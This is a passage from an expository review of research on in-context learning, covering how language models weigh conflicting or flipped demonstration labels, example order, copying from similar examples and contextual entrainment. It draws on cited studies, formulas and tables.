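$$\ln\frac{\text{weight on memorising}}{\text{weight on generalising}}=g\,T^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

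*T* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss, Δ*K* is a penalty for its greater complexity, and *g* and α are fitted constants. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, so the network generalises. The advantage grows with training and can eventually outweigh the penalty. Storing more urns takes more information, which increases the penalty and delays memorisation. The researchers fitted three parameters across many training runs, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' outputs in the urn experiments.

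Partway through this transition, a network's prediction is a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, it would give red a probability of 0.80 in the two-urn example. The weights are set during training and stay the same across prompts, whereas a fully Bayesian observer would also revise them based on the sequence.

*In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar et al., 2024) found similar agreement on a range of mathematical functions. Where the Bayesian prediction could be calculated, high-capacity transformers came close to it. They could also learn kinds of function that had not appeared in training, but then they departed from the Bayesian prediction. Models may also depart from it when demonstrations conflict, if they have rarely encountered such mixtures. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences like those in training, each from a single process, so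 it does not yet predict what a network does when one prompt combines two processes.

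## The view that prior knowledge outweighs the examples

A model trained on many film reviews can tell a hostile review from a friendly one without any examples. On this view, the examples in a prompt mostly show such a model which task to do and what form the answer should take, while the answer itself comes from what the model learned in training. Labels that are wrong or that disagree with each other should therefore do little harm.

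The view is compatible with Xie and colleagues' formula if the demonstrations only select a concept whose answers the model learned in pretraining. It predicts almost nothing about the "3@7" prompt, where a model has no clear prior preference. The evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers randomised, flipped or corrupted the labels of tasks with familiar labels to see how much the model's answers changed.

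### Random labels

In the best-known experiment, from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models that are now several generations old, the largest of them GPT-3. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations from a task such as sentiment analysis or paraphrase detection. Replacing every label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels mostly lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

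Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues swapped the inputs for unrelated sentences, scores usually fell by a further 3 to 16 points. They concluded that demonstrations help by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

But random labels are a weak test of whether a model learns from labels. Suppose a task has two labels and the model treats each demonstration as evidence for the usual labelling or for its reverse. Random labels support both about equally, so the evidence roughly cancels and a prior preference can decide the answer. The evidence doesn't cancel exactly, since at least 10 of 16 random labels will be wrong in 23 per cent of prompts. Still, a model with a moderately strong preference could learn a good deal from labels and lose only a few points of accuracy when the labels are random.

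Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations whose labels are all wrong, which are a better test. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification. The multiple-choice result is less surprising than it looks, because a question with several wrong options gives the model no single reversed rule to follow.

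### What the average concealed

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that tasks differed widely despite the small average loss. Using 17 classification datasets, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. In their main setup, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each one-point drop in that percentage, so going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points on average. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

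Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers obtained the model's answers. The direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method chooses the label that makes the input most probable. Min and colleagues used both. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method made accuracy less sensitive to wrong labels, possibly because the probability of a long input depends more on what the model learned in pretraining.

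They also found that the least sensitive tasks were mostly ones where the model did little or no better than random guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly lower its scores. An average that includes such tasks therefore makes models look more resistant to bad labels than they are.

Yoo and colleagues compare tasks by dividing the accuracy lost when random labels replace correct ones by the accuracy gained from correct demonstrations over none. If accuracy is 50 per cent without demonstrations, 80 per cent with correct ones and 70 per cent with random labels, the ratio is 10/30, so a third of the benefit depends on correct labels. If accuracy without demonstrations were 70 per cent instead, the same 10-point loss would be the whole benefit.

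### Flipping a growing share of the labels

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, tested the mixture more directly. They used tasks with two labels and prompts with 32 demonstrations, 16 per class, and flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. With a quarter flipped, 24 demonstrations support the usual labelling and eight support its reverse. With half flipped, the labels are equivalent to random ones. With all flipped, the demonstrations agree with each other and conflict only with the model's prior preference.

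The researchers scored answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed flipped labels would score below 50 per cent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with no labels flipped to 22.5 per cent with all of them flipped, where a complete reversal would have produced 9.7 per cent. Google's PaLM base models fell as low as 31 per cent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to guessing level, and small models' accuracy barely changed. Instruction tuning made PaLM less able to follow flipped labels, though *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary labels restores this ability.

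These results rule out the strongest form of the view, at least for the larger models. If labels only helped a model identify the task, reversing them all could not push accuracy far below chance. Results with only some labels flipped are weaker evidence of how a model divides its probability between the labels. Under greedy decoding, the model's answer switches suddenly once more than half the labels are flipped, whether the model matches its probabilities to the label proportions or favors the majority label. The average over many queries can still change gradually, because the model's prior preference may be stronger on some queries than on others.

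### Ordinary labelling errors

Real datasets rarely have all their labels reversed, but many contain some errors. Kang, Son and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, corrupted up to half the labels in the collections from which they drew demonstrations, and put 10 demonstrations in each prompt. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy when prompts used the demonstrations most similar to the query. The last column is calculated for an imaginary model with no prior preference. This model follows whichever of two opposite labellings most of its 10 demonstrations support, and breaks ties at random.

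| Share of labels corrupted | Paraphrases | Five-way sentiment | Hate speech | Majority of 10, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.3 | 47.7 | 74.6 | 100 |
| 10% | 72.1 | 46.4 | 71.5 | 99.9 |
| 20% | 70.3 | 44.8 | 67.5 | 98 |
| 30% | 67.9 | 42.7 | 65.9 | 90 |
| 40% | 62.3 | 40.3 | 57.5 | 73 |
| 50% | 62.3 | 39.2 | 57.5 | 50 |

A model can therefore tolerate a few wrong labels without any prior knowledge of the task, because the correct labels outnumber them. Five-way sentiment classification is also easier than it appears, because even with half the labels corrupted, the correct label is still four times as common as any particular wrong one.

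Robustness can also come from the choice of demonstrations. Kang and colleagues found that one of their retrieval methods mostly selected tweets without hate speech. Accuracy was lower with this method but fell less as errors increased. The less balanced labels could make the model look robust regardless of its prior knowledge of hate speech.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on stored answers. It analyses a simplified one-layer transformer that learns linear relationships from examples. If the transformer's capacity is limited, the best network uses only the directions in which the inputs vary most, so noise in the other directions can't affect its predictions. A small model may therefore be less affected by bad labels because it extracts less from the examples, rather than because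 it has a strong prior.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, argue that demonstrations can help a model in two separate ways. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels, regardless of how they are paired. In task learning, it learns from the demonstrations which label goes with which input. The researchers measured recognition by using random labels. They measured learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, so that the model could work out the right answer only from the pairings.

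They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed largely flat as the models grew or the number of examples increased, though even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with the normal ones.

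This helps to reconcile the earlier findings, because Min and colleagues mostly used models below 20 billion parameters with 16 demonstrations, and recognition accounts for much of the performance under those conditions. But scores with random labels do not measure recognition alone, since a model that can learn pairings may also learn the accidental ones in a random list, which would lower its score. Better recognition in larger models could therefore be offset by more interference from the labels, leaving the curve looking flat.

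Pan and colleagues acknowledge that learning abstract labels might involve recognition. A model could recognise that the inputs are reviews, sort them by sentiment using what it already knows, and learn only that "1" means negative. The experiment would still show that the model uses the pairings in the prompt, but not that it learned to judge sentiment from them.

### What the probabilities reveal

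Most of these studies measured performance by the answers the models chose. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) also measured the probabilities the models gave to answers, using LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks. When a model did better than chance after seeing correctly labeled examples, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the correct answer. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average log probability of the correct answer fell by 0.51 nats on film-review sentiment and by 0.80 on news topics.

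A fall of 0.51 nats multiplies a probability by about 0.60. A model that had given the correct label a probability of 0.95 would now give it 0.57 and still choose it, so an experiment that recorded only the answer would show no effect.

Kossen and colleagues give the influence of prior knowledge as one of four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little change. The others are that 16 demonstrations are too few to show an effect that grows with prompt length, that only one of the earlier models was very large, and that some tasks were probably too hard for the models. Kossen and colleagues also asked models to identify which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. Nearly all the models beat chance, so they must have learned the relationship from the labels in the prompt.

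When every demonstration had a flipped label, the models learned to predict flipped labels well above chance, but their certainty levelled off lower than with the usual labels. A written explanation that the labels were reversed helped at first but made no difference later. Kossen and colleagues conclude that more examples do not remove the effect of preferences from pretraining.

Kossen and colleagues therefore dispute Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override prior knowledge, although the two sets of results are compatible. Wei and colleagues count prior knowledge as overridden when most answers follow the flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues use a much higher standard, requiring the model to become as certain of flipped labels as of ordinary ones. They also found that smaller models respond to flipped labels, contrary to Wei and colleagues' conclusion.

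A lasting preference for the usual label is hard to explain if the model weights every example equally, since enough examples would outweigh any finite prior. It would make sense if old examples lost influence but the preference did not. Gupta and colleagues fitted a discount factor of 0.88 to two models' coin predictions. At that rate, a list of any length carries the weight of at most about 8.3 undiscounted examples. If a permanent preference for the usual label carried the weight of four, the probability of the flipped label could never exceed 8.3/12.3, or 0.68.

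Kossen and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of usual and flipped labels within one prompt. In one version the usual labels came first, in another the flipped labels came first, and in a third the two alternated. The predictions differed across the three versions and leaned towards the labelling nearer the query. A model that relied only on its prior knowledge would have given the same answers each time.

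### "Semantic Anchors" and its zero

The more recent *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) states this view in its strongest form. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using up to eight demonstrations whose labels were all inverted. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition and concludes that such prompts cannot make small models reverse the meaning of their labels.

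The score is zero by definition, because the formula counts a prediction only if it equals both the true label and the inverted label. These two labels always differ, since inversion swaps positive and negative in the sentiment task and moves every label to a different one in the three-way and four-way tasks. Even a model that learned the inverted rule perfectly would therefore score zero.

The paper describes an override as a prediction that is correct under the inverted mapping, which corresponds to a different figure that it also reports. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations, 51.6 per cent of predictions matched the inverted label on one film-review dataset and 52.6 per cent on another. These figures are 100 minus the accuracies of 48.4 and 47.4 per cent. The model had scored over 90 per cent on both datasets without demonstrations, so eight inverted examples moved it roughly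 halfway towards a full reversal.

The base version of the same model moved further. The table shows how often its answers matched the true labels on the second dataset.

| Inverted demonstrations | Accuracy on the true labels | Predictions that match the inverted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 33.6% |
| 8 | 37.4% | 62.6% |

With eight demonstrations, most of the answers followed the inverted rule, and the share was still rising quickly. The prompts also included an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative, which supports the usual labelling and probably slowed the shift to the inverted rule.

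Some results support a strong preference for prior knowledge. Gemma-3-4B still answered 81.6 per cent of the same questions correctly after eight inverted examples. On four-way news topics, 43.9 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers matched the true labels and only 20.8 per cent matched the inverted ones. About a third matched neither, which suggests that the examples disrupted the usual rule without fully teaching the new one.

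Other recent results also vary by task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels from demonstrations, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters and little or no attention. By contrast, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone worked very poorly when the model had to answer "no" for "yes" on a reasoning task, while training on the examples worked much better.

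### More examples and repeated statements

Eight or 16 demonstrations may be too few. Bigelow and colleagues tested this with a task from Agarwal and colleagues' (2024) work on many-shot prompts, which contain dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. The model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the three labels swapped around. Bigelow and colleagues found the same S-shaped change as with personas, but it took substantially more demonstrations.

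Their formula for accumulating evidence shows why a stronger preference can demand so many more. The two answers are equally likely when the evidence cancels the prior preference, which happens at

$$N=\left(\frac{-b}{c}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With the same illustrative values as before, *c* = 1 and α = 0.5, strengthening the preference from *b* = −4 to *b* = −8 moves this point from 16 examples to 64, and *b* = −12 moves it to 144. In an experiment that stopped at 16 examples, the two stronger preferences would still outweigh the examples, although enough additional examples would eventually outweigh both. The plateau that Kossen and colleagues report may be consistent with this. Their prompts could hold only as many examples as the older models accepted, and a curve that rises ever more slowly can look flat over a limited range.

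Repetition can work much faster when the prompt states a fact outright. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. For the Pythia models, a family of base models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they included up to eight copies of the statement. With two copies, models of every size preferred the false capital in 85 to 97 per cent of prompts. With four and eight copies, the figure was close to its maximum.

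These are repeated statements about what the question asks, so a model can answer by copying. Flipped labels are harder because the model has to apply the reversed rule to a new input. Still, as with the persona examples, the amount of evidence mattered even though all of it supported the same answer.

The strength of a prior preference also depends on the prompt's wording. In the usual question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B almost never preferred the real capital to the false one. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model preferred the real capital in 95 per cent of cases.

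### A preference can hide the response to the mixture

A model can respond to every demonstration and still give the same answer at every mixture ratio. Suppose it classifies inputs perfectly and treats its prior preference as a number of extra demonstrations with the usual labels. The table shows the probability of the usual label for a prompt with 32 demonstrations.

| Share of labels flipped | No prior | Prior worth 8 | Prior worth 32 | Prior worth 96 |
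|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When the prior is equivalent to 96 demonstrations, greedy decoding always produces the usual label, so accuracy is 100 per cent in every row. The probability of that label still falls steadily, with a slope of 0.25 against the mixture ratio. Flat accuracy therefore shows that the preference is strong relative to the number of demonstrations, but not that the model ignores them. Only flat probabilities would show that, and Kossen and colleagues found that the probabilities usually change.

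Arbitrary labels largely remove this problem. If the labels are A and B, a model is unlikely to associate either one with a hostile review in advance. Kossen and colleagues found that models learned such labels equally well whichever way they were assigned, more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones. Pan and colleagues noticed that models associate "0" with negative, so they assigned the symbols afresh for each prompt, a precaution worth copying.

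A fair test of the mixture would pair hostile reviews with A and friendly ones with B in, for example, 24 demonstrations, reverse the pairing in eight, and measure the probability the model gives each letter. It would also need prompts in which all 32 demonstrations agree. If a model barely beats chance on those prompts, a probability near one half on the mixed prompts could mean that it failed to learn the pairing.

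Wei and colleagues varied the mixture ratio with familiar labels and, in a separate experiment, used the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar" in demonstrations that agreed. Larger models lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the familiar labels, so they could evidently learn such pairings. The closest existing test that combines a varied ratio with arbitrary pairings is Xiong and colleagues' mixture of the two copying tasks, in which the average probabilities followed the ratio.

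## The view that position and copying decide

On the fourth view, an example's position or its resemblance to the query can matter more than how many examples agree with it. In the "3@7" prompt, the line 7@5=5 is the closest line to the query and shares the digit 7 with it, so it could make a model more likely to answer 7 even though six lines support 3.

Suppose example *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and the weights add up to one. The probability of an answer is then the total weight of the examples that support it:

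$$P(\text{answer})=\sum_{i\ \text{supports the answer}} w_i$$

Matching is the special case in which all *n* examples have weight 1/*n*. The discount factor γ that Gupta and colleagues fitted gives another special case, in which an example's weight depends only on how far back it is. The fourth view allows any pattern of weights, so testing it means moving one example to different positions while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

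### One wrong example at each position

Jiao and colleagues ran this test on two tasks. In the first, operator induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. One prompt gives 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then asks for 6 ? 3. Three examples use addition and one uses subtraction, so the answer is 9 under the majority rule and 3 under the corrupted rule. In the second task, invented words stand for colours and objects. "Zandolex" means purple in three examples and blue in one, and the model has to say what colour "zandolex frivenmox" is.

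Prior knowledge helps little in either task. Without examples, the models scored 32 to 42 per cent on the operators, close to the one in three expected from guessing, and 3 to 8 per cent on the invented words.

The researchers tested two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion. Each prompt had four, six or eight examples, and the researchers corrupted one at a time, trying every position. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 points in the worst case, in operator induction. It still fell when seven of eight examples followed the correct rule. These losses occurred even though the prompts asked the models to think step by step before answering and the Qwen3 models ran in extended thinking mode.

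How much accuracy fell depended on the corrupted example's position. Jiao and colleagues measure positional bias as the variance of the accuracy loss across positions, which would be zero if the loss were the same at every position.

### Whether the minority rule gets more than its share

Of the answers that turned wrong, 81 per cent followed the corrupted rule for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. The shares of all answers are smaller. If 16 answers in 100 turn wrong and 81 per cent of those follow the corrupted rule, that rule accounts for only about 13 of the 100.

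If one example in eight follows a different rule from the rest, matching gives that rule's answer a probability of 12.5 per cent, while majority choice gives it almost none. An observer who assumes that one of the two rules produced all eight examples, with 10 per cent errors, would favour the majority's rule by 9⁶ to 1, or 531,441 to 1.

The accuracy that models would lose by matching can be estimated from their accuracy on unanimous prompts. The expected losses below assume that a corrupted example displaces correct answers in proportion to its share of the prompt, and are averaged over the four models and two tasks.

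| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy with no conflict | Share of the corrupted example | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 25% | 23 points |
| 6 | 89% | 16.7% | 15 points |
| 8 | 90% | 12.5% | 11 points |

The three losses average 16 points, the same as the reported figure, although Jiao and colleagues may have weighted the prompt lengths differently. Some errors followed neither rule, so on average the corrupted rule probably accounted for slightly less than its share of the answers.

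That agreement does not show that the models weighed the examples equally. Suppose a model always follows the last of eight examples and ignores the others. It gives the wrong answer when the corrupted example is last and the right answer at the other seven positions, so it is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time on average. The same holds for any set of weights, because they add up to one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=\frac{1}{n}$$

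An average over all positions therefore looks like matching no matter how unequal the weights are. If the examples were in random order, a model that relied heavily on a few positions would also produce the straight lines that Xiong and colleagues report for mixtures of two tasks, so those lines would not rule out unequal weights.

In the worst case, accuracy fell by 58 points, so at least 58 answers in 100 went from right to wrong. Even if the model picked at random between the two wrong operators, so that only half of those answers followed the corrupted rule, that rule would account for 29 per cent of all answers. The one example of that rule made up at most 25 per cent of the prompt, so in that position it counted for more than its share.

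The losses under greedy decoding support the same conclusion. A model that weighed the examples equally and answered directly would have lost nothing, so the corrupted example seems sometimes to have outweighed all the others combined. But these models reasoned before answering, and a mistake while reconciling the corrupted example with the rest could also have caused the losses.

Jiao and colleagues also report probabilities for a version of the task in which the model names the operation instead of applying it. With four unanimous examples, the correct name had a probability of 0.532 at the network's last layer. With one example corrupted, this fell to 0.393, a drop of 26 per cent, which is close to the quarter that matching predicts. But the corrupted rule's name had a probability of 0.221, more than a quarter of 0.532 (0.133). Counting only the two names, it had 36 per cent of the probability,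 compared with 25 per cent of the examples. This suggests that the minority rule got more than its share, but the evidence is limited because other outputs had 39 per cent of the probability.

### Order effects in older models

Soon after few-example prompts became common, researchers noticed that the order of the examples mattered. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of the four moved accuracy from 54 to 93 per cent. They identified a majority-label bias, towards answers that are frequent in the prompt, and a recency bias, towards answers near its end. The recency bias could outweigh the majority-label bias. After three positive reviews and then one negative, nearly 90 per cent of the model's predictions were negative. Half the test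 reviews were positive, so the model must have misclassified at least three quarters of the positive ones.

However, these examples did not conflict. Each review had its correct label, so a model that followed their shared rule would have ignored how many reviews had each label. The recency bias made the model favour a recent word. In operator induction, the corrupted example instead changes the rule the model applies. For example, 7 ? 2 = 5 leads a model to subtract and answer 3 for 6 ? 3, rather than repeat the 5.

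A simple correction can remove much of a model's bias towards a word. Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with a meaningless input such as "N/A". With one prompt, the model gave this input a 61.8 per cent probability of being positive. They then rescaled the model's probabilities so that the meaningless input was equally likely to receive each label, which raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With another prompt, the model would have classified 94 per cent of reviews correctly if the threshold for "positive" had been 0.68 instead of 0.5. It could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, but the prompt had made it assign too high a probability to "positive". A single adjustment of this kind can't undo the effect of a wrong operator, which produces a different wrong answer for each query.

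A bias towards the last label is only part of the explanation, even for sentiment. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. An order that gave 88.7 per cent accuracy in one GPT-2 model gave 51.6 per cent in the next smaller one. The rankings of the orders in two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Adding examples did not reliably reduce the variation between orders, which stayed high in GPT-2 even after the researchers applied Zhao and colleagues' correction. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effects of reordering examples and choosing different ones, also describes universally good orders as hard to find.

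### Late examples or early ones

More recent experiments disagree about which end of a prompt has more influence. The coin-flip studies found that models gave more weight to recent flips, and Kossen and colleagues found that predictions leaned towards the labelling nearest the query. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found an even stronger effect in repeated choices. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options 100 times and, after each choice, saw what both had paid. The models picked the option that had just paid more 78 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. People did so 67 per cent of the time. When the risky option produced a rare large loss, the models avoided it on the next choice, but the effect had almost disappeared by the choice after that.

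Other studies find that early material has more influence. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen current models lists of 2,000 short items, such as arithmetic problems or sentences from film reviews, and asked which of two labels applied to most of them. The split was always 1,100 to 900, and only the order changed. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst orders, and by about 90 points for some models. Models generally did best when the majority items came first, and more than half did worst when those items were in the middle.

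The models' written reasoning suggests that the advantage of early items may come from stopping too soon, not from giving those items more weight in a judgement about the whole list. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers, and 72 per cent mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. A model that judged only those items would always be right when the majority came first and always wrong when it came in the middle or at the end. With the items in random order, it would be right about 92 per cent of the time. The evidence is incomplete because this analysis covered only wrong answers and a model may use items that it does not mention.

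The preference for early material can be small in shorter prompts. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document supporting each answer to a yes-or-no question. The models were more likely to keep their original answer if the document supporting it came first, but for Llama-3.1-70B the difference was only 3.5 per cent.

Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the tasks. A model that continues a sequence or reacts to the latest result may depend heavily on recent text, while a model that works through a long list may never reach the end. Layout also matters. Li and colleagues found that putting new coin flips on the same line as the old ones removed almost all their influence.

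Recency effects may also be stronger when a model has little prior knowledge of the task. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports that they were 43 per cent stronger on such tasks, which would make order especially important in prompts like "3@7". However, the comparison covers only eight types of task, and the correlation between prior knowledge and recency was moderate (−0.49).

A model may also contain opposing tendencies that nearly cancel. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found a group of components that work against whichever label appeared most recently. When they disabled these components, the model became biased towards that label. If the observed order effect is the difference between two larger tendencies, a modest change in the model or the prompt could reverse it. That would help explain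 why good example orders transfer so poorly between models.

### Copying from an example like the query

An example that resembles the query can have extra influence on the model's answer, wherever it appears in the prompt. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) had a model classify product reviews. They included an example whose input was identical to the query and checked how often the model repeated that example's label.

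| Label on the identical example | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Incorrect | 73.9% | 81.7% |

If a prompt includes the review to be classified as an example with an incorrect label, a model that classified the review by its content would rarely choose that label. Lyu and colleagues use the term "copying effect" for a model's tendency to repeat the label of an example that matches or closely resembles the query. They also found that random labels did much more harm when the examples were similar to the query than when they were randomly chosen. Min and colleagues used randomly chosen examples, which helps explain why random labels did so little harm in their experiment.

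Copying the answer from an identical input is often reasonable, though. If every input has one output, a previous answer to the same question is better evidence than any number of answers to other questions. Copying is harder to justify when the examples are only similar to the query. Lyu and colleagues had to prevent such copying because their method finds sentences similar to the query and gives them random labels. They replaced each sentence with the one next to it in the source text, and each label with a synonym, such as "good" for "great". On product reviews, the two changes raised GPT-J's accuracy from 62.1 to 80.1 per cent.

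Similar wording can also lead a model to copy a method. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes a geometry problem that needed a different approach from its most similar worked example. The model tended to reuse the example's steps and reached a wrong conclusion. A less similar example with the right structure helped more. This single illustration does not show how often such errors occur.

*Task Schema and Binding* attributes most failures in one of its experiments to attention to the wrong example. In 8 of 11 failures, the model gave another example's output. The paper calls these cases recency bias, but its definition counts any other example's output, wherever it appears, so the result is better evidence of copying than of recency.

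Repetition can have a similar effect. In Naphade's experiments, several paraphrases of one opposing document changed models' answers in 70 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 63 to 68 per cent for distinct opposing documents. Paraphrases add little new evidence, so the models' answers seem to have depended more on the amount of text than on the amount of independent support. The advantage of paraphrases shrank in most cases when the prompt already contained a document on each side.

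### Words that gain probability by appearing

A word can become more likely in a model's output merely because it is in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They placed a short text before a question, such as the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. This raised the probability of the word from that text, even when they had chosen it at random. The probability typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and could increase by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

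Unlike sequence copying, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again, entrainment doesn't need A to be repeated. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in tests of 26 models.

Entrainment could favour a minority answer if the first appearance of a word adds more probability than later ones. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports results that fit this idea. The models saw eight examples and then labelled descriptions as "dog" or "cat". With four examples of each label, Qwen3-8B labelled 86 per cent of the dog descriptions correctly. With one "dog" label and seven "cat" labels, it got 42 per cent right, and with no "dog" labels it got none right. The first "dog" label therefore added 42 percentage points, and the next three together added about 44.

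Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of possible answers. When the examples used five nonsense words as labels, those words received 42 to 67 per cent of the probability in four models, while "dog" received less than 0.2 per cent. Liu considers this inconsistent with Bayesian accounts, but a Bayesian observer who had seen eight nonsense labels in a row would have good reason to expect a ninth. Matching also gives no probability to a label that never appears. The result therefore shows that a label's presence in the examples matters a great deal, but not which view is correct.

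Entrainment is unlikely to decide the answer to the "3@7" prompt. The digits 3 and 7 each appear once above the query and once in it, so entrainment should raise their probabilities about equally. Entrainment also poorly explains most errors in operator induction, where a model usually has to calculate the wrong answer rather than copy it from the prompt.

### When accuracy cannot reveal the cue

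In many prompts, the latest answer is also the most common one, or the one whose input looks most like the query. A model can then answer correctly using any of these cues, so its accuracy does not show which one it used. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, created an exact version of this problem by training 75 small transformers, each with 26 million parameters, on artificial documents that assigned values to objects and later changed them. In everyday terms, a document might state three times that a box is red, then once that it is blue, and finally ask for its colour. The correct answer was always the latest value, which in every training document was also the rarest, so a model could learn to rely on either recency or rarity.

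All 75 models reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. To separate the cues, the researchers changed all but one of the early "red" statements to "blue". Blue was still the latest value, but red was now the rare one. This edit should make red more likely relative to blue if a model relies on rarity, and less likely if repetition makes a value more likely.

The models covered 25 training settings, with three models in each that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one setting, the edit favoured red in 10 per cent of documents for one model, 48 per cent for another and 98 per cent for the third. The proportions for the three models differed by more than 30 percentage points in 13 of the 25 settings. Testing more documents on a single model would not have revealed this variation, because the sampling error was only about 2.5 points.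 Since the two cues always agreed during training, favouring one over the other did not reduce the loss, and each model's preference depended on chance differences in training.

The results also depended on when in training a model was tested. Early on, many models used a positional shortcut, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. When the answer could be at three equally likely distances, this shortcut could be right at most a third of the time. If tested just before they abandoned it, 32 of the 75 models would have strongly favoured a repeated value, although they had not yet learned to look up the right object. Another model changed which cue it relied on long after it had mastered the task. The edit favoured red in 23 per cent of documents at training step 6,000 and in about 94 per cent by the end, while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

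A behavioural study of conflicting demonstrations needs prompts in which the possible cues point to different answers. Jiao and colleagues separate the effect of position from that of number by moving the corrupted example through every position while keeping the majority the same size. They do not separately control how closely that example resembles the query. They also test only four models, each with a single training history, so a difference between Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B could reflect their data, their design or chance.

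Chance probably matters less in large models than in Liao and Liang's experiment. Ordinary text contains many lists in which the latest entry and the most common one differ, so pretraining pushes a model somewhat toward one cue over the other. The strength of this push depends on how often the cues disagree in the training text, which researchers have not measured for the models in these studies.

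## What happens inside the model

In the first two views, the model represents the competing rules and weighs them. In the fourth, it could instead copy from particular examples without weighing any rules. Researchers often can't distinguish these processes from the output alone, because both could give 3 a probability of 0.75 in the "3@7" prompt. They have therefore examined the model's activations.

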